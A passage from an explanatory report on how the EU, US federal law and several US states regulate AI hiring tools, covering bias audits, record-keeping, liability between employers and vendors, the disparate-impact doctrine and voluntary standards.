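Sex and age are not in the GDPR's special categories, so employers can already compare selection rates for women and men, or for older and younger applicants, under the ordinary data-protection rules. Article 4a therefore matters most for ethnicity and disability. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor. Article 4a permits employers to check for bias but does not require them to.

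American states mostly leave testing to the employer, and New York City's yearly audit requirement remains unusual. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes California's civil-rights rules as already imposing anti-discrimination duties on users of automated tools. Those rules do not require an audit, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested its tool, how well, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, though ignoring a poor result would count against them. Illinois bans the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, and the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected traits, but it doesn't require an audit either.

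### Keeping records

Colorado requires employers and vendors to keep compliance records for at least three years. California's civil-rights rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The AI Act requires employers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. It requires vendors to keep technical documentation for ten years.

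Six months is short compared with the pace of litigation. The Workday case will be more than four years old when the court hears arguments about the wider group claim. An employer that deleted its logs after six months would have no record of how the tool scored a particular applicant. Vendors also update their models often, so even a complete log is of limited use if nobody can rerun the version that produced the score. Version identifiers and change logs would help, and Colorado lists both among the records that companies may need to keep.

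### Who pays when a tool discriminates

The Colorado law divides liability for discrimination between employer and vendor according to fault. If an applicant wins $200,000 from a hospital and its vendor under the state's anti-discrimination law, and the court attributes 60% of the fault to the vendor, the vendor is liable for $120,000 and the hospital for $80,000. A contract that made the hospital cover the vendor's share would be void, although both can buy insurance.

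The vendor is liable only if the hospital used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. If the vendor's documentation warned against using its score as an automatic cut-off and the hospital did so anyway, the hospital would probably bear the whole loss. This gives vendors a good reason to write clear instructions, but also to write very restrictive ones that they know customers will ignore.

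The law creates no new right to sue, so an applicant who never receives the 30-day letter can only complain to the attorney general. If she suspects discrimination, she can still sue under existing law. Illinois gives applicants a more direct route. Its Human Rights Act prohibits discriminatory use of AI, and applicants can file a complaint under the act and later go to court.

In the EU, fines for breaking the AI Act's high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Job applicants don't receive this money and have to claim compensation under the GDPR or national discrimination law. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove harm caused by AI.

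### Duties that legislators dropped or postponed

Colorado's 2024 law would have required employers and vendors to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required employers to have a risk-management programme and carry out regular impact assessments. The law that replaced it drops all of these duties, along with reports to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

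Governor Jared Polis criticised the 2024 law's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and businesses called it burdensome. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement on 27 April, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The court's order also covers replacement laws, so a renewed challenge by xAI could delay enforcement of the new one beyond January.

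The new law gives individuals more information but no longer requires impact assessments, the duty most likely to reveal discrimination between groups. However, New York's experience suggests that many employers would have done these assessments badly or not at all.

The EU kept its requirements for recruitment tools but postponed the date they apply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the amending regulation, this was because of delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply before there were agreed standards for measuring compliance.

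A grace period extends the delay for some tools. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The exemption may not last long for products built on language models, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and doing so could count as a significant design change. A vendor could also postpone an improvement to stay exempt.

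### The federal position on disparate impact

Disparate impact is especially important for AI because a biased tool may use proxies that nobody deliberately chose. According to SHRM, the Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Once an applicant shows that a practice screens out more people from one protected group, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

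On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that these provisions are unconstitutional as the commission interprets and applies them. The opinion also rejects the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document containing the four-fifths rule. The Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reports that the opinion treats disparate impact as a way to uncover intentional discrimination and objects to liability based on effects alone.

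Under the opinion, an employer would only have to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. They would also have to identify a less harmful alternative that serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

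If the hospital's software rejects everyone with a recent career break, and this removes more women than men, the usual reading of Title VII requires the hospital to prove that the rule is necessary for payroll work. Under the opinion, it might be enough that people without a break need less training on average. The requirement to identify a specific practice is harder to meet when a vendor won't disclose how its tool combines several features, but the statute allows courts to treat a process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements.

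The opinion guides federal agencies, and several changed their policies before or soon after it was issued. The EEOC has stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green, over an objection from Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who cited the growing use of AI tools with inherent biases. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

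The opinion doesn't repeal the statute or bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. Applicants can sue privately without the EEOC's support, though they lose an investigator that could have obtained the employer's data. Littler, an employment law firm, points out that state claims also continue. An employer in California or Illinois therefore gains little protection from the change in federal policy.

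That could change if a court accepts the opinion's constitutional argument, which Crowell & Moring expect employers to raise in future cases. A broad ruling might weaken state laws too, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection also binds the states. Until a court rules that way, rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove advice on how to prove that a selection test is job-related but leave much of employers' liability in place.

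### The dispute over cost, coverage and enforcement

The debate over compliance costs has favoured employers. The EU regulation describes a heavier compliance burden than expected, with particular concern for small companies. But the duties differ greatly in cost. A hospital can use a template to send Colorado's 30-day letter to 270 rejected applicants, while a careful bias test requires data and a statistician and must be repeated whenever the vendor changes the model. Legislators have tended to drop the expensive duties, which are the ones that could detect discrimination, and keep the cheap ones.

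In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have banned sole reliance on AI in hiring, performance evaluations, discipline and dismissal, and required notices before and after its use, according to the CHRO Association, which represents HR executives. Mintz's *California Passes “No Robo Bosses” Act* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for "overly broad restrictions" and argued that forthcoming privacy rules would partly cover the same uses. Those rules apply only to businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy act, and only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

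The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the narrower bill that replaced SB 7, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026). The new bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that employers' pursuit of productivity needed human oversight. A California Legislature committee analysis of SB 7 cites UC Berkeley Labor Center researchers who found that employers use automated systems for decisions on wages, schedules, evaluations, hiring and dismissal, but SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. Legislators also amended SB 947 to replace "worker" with "employee", which probably excludes many contractors, and a right to 12 months of data with a right to a description of the data.

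Legislators removed workers' right to sue under SB 947. Violations carry a civil penalty of $500 each, so an employer that dismissed 20 people without the required check would owe $10,000, although a court can also order other remedies. In Colorado, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. It is hard to see how such a small team could check thousands of employers. For most violations, companies get 60 days to correct the problem before the state can take them to court.

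Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that until Congress passes new laws, traditional civil-rights law is one of the few ways to hold employers to account. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she says any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. But federal enforcement was limited even before the opinion could have much effect. The EEOC filed about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026, about as many as the year before (Littler, 2026). Private lawsuits can fill some of this gap, but fear of them also discourages bias testing. A law requiring everyone to test and report could reduce that problem, because no employer would expose itself to lawsuits by being the only one to do so.

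### Voluntary standards

Companies can also follow voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the hospital, this would mean making someone responsible for the screening tool, describing whom it affects, testing it and acting on the results. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and an outside body can certify that the company meets them.

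Both standards let companies choose their own tests and decide which results are acceptable. A certificate therefore shows that a vendor has policies and follows a process, but not that its tool selects good payroll clerks or treats women and men equally. Colorado's 2024 law would have given companies that followed these standards some legal protection. The law that replaced it has no such provision, so companies have less incentive to adopt the standards.

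Industrial psychologists, who study how to select and manage workers, first examine the scores a selection tool produces. Their American professional body, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), recommended in 2023 that AI-based assessments meet the same standards as other employment tests. The scores should predict job performance, be consistent when people are reassessed, measure characteristics that matter for the job and be fair to different groups. The employer should also document the evidence well enough for someone else to check it.

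These recommendations are more demanding than the management standards, and most language-model screeners would struggle to meet them because there is hardly any evidence that their scores predict job performance. A small employer with one vacancy for a payroll clerk can't run its own validation study, but it can ask the vendor for a study of similar jobs, with results by sex, age and race, before signing the contract.
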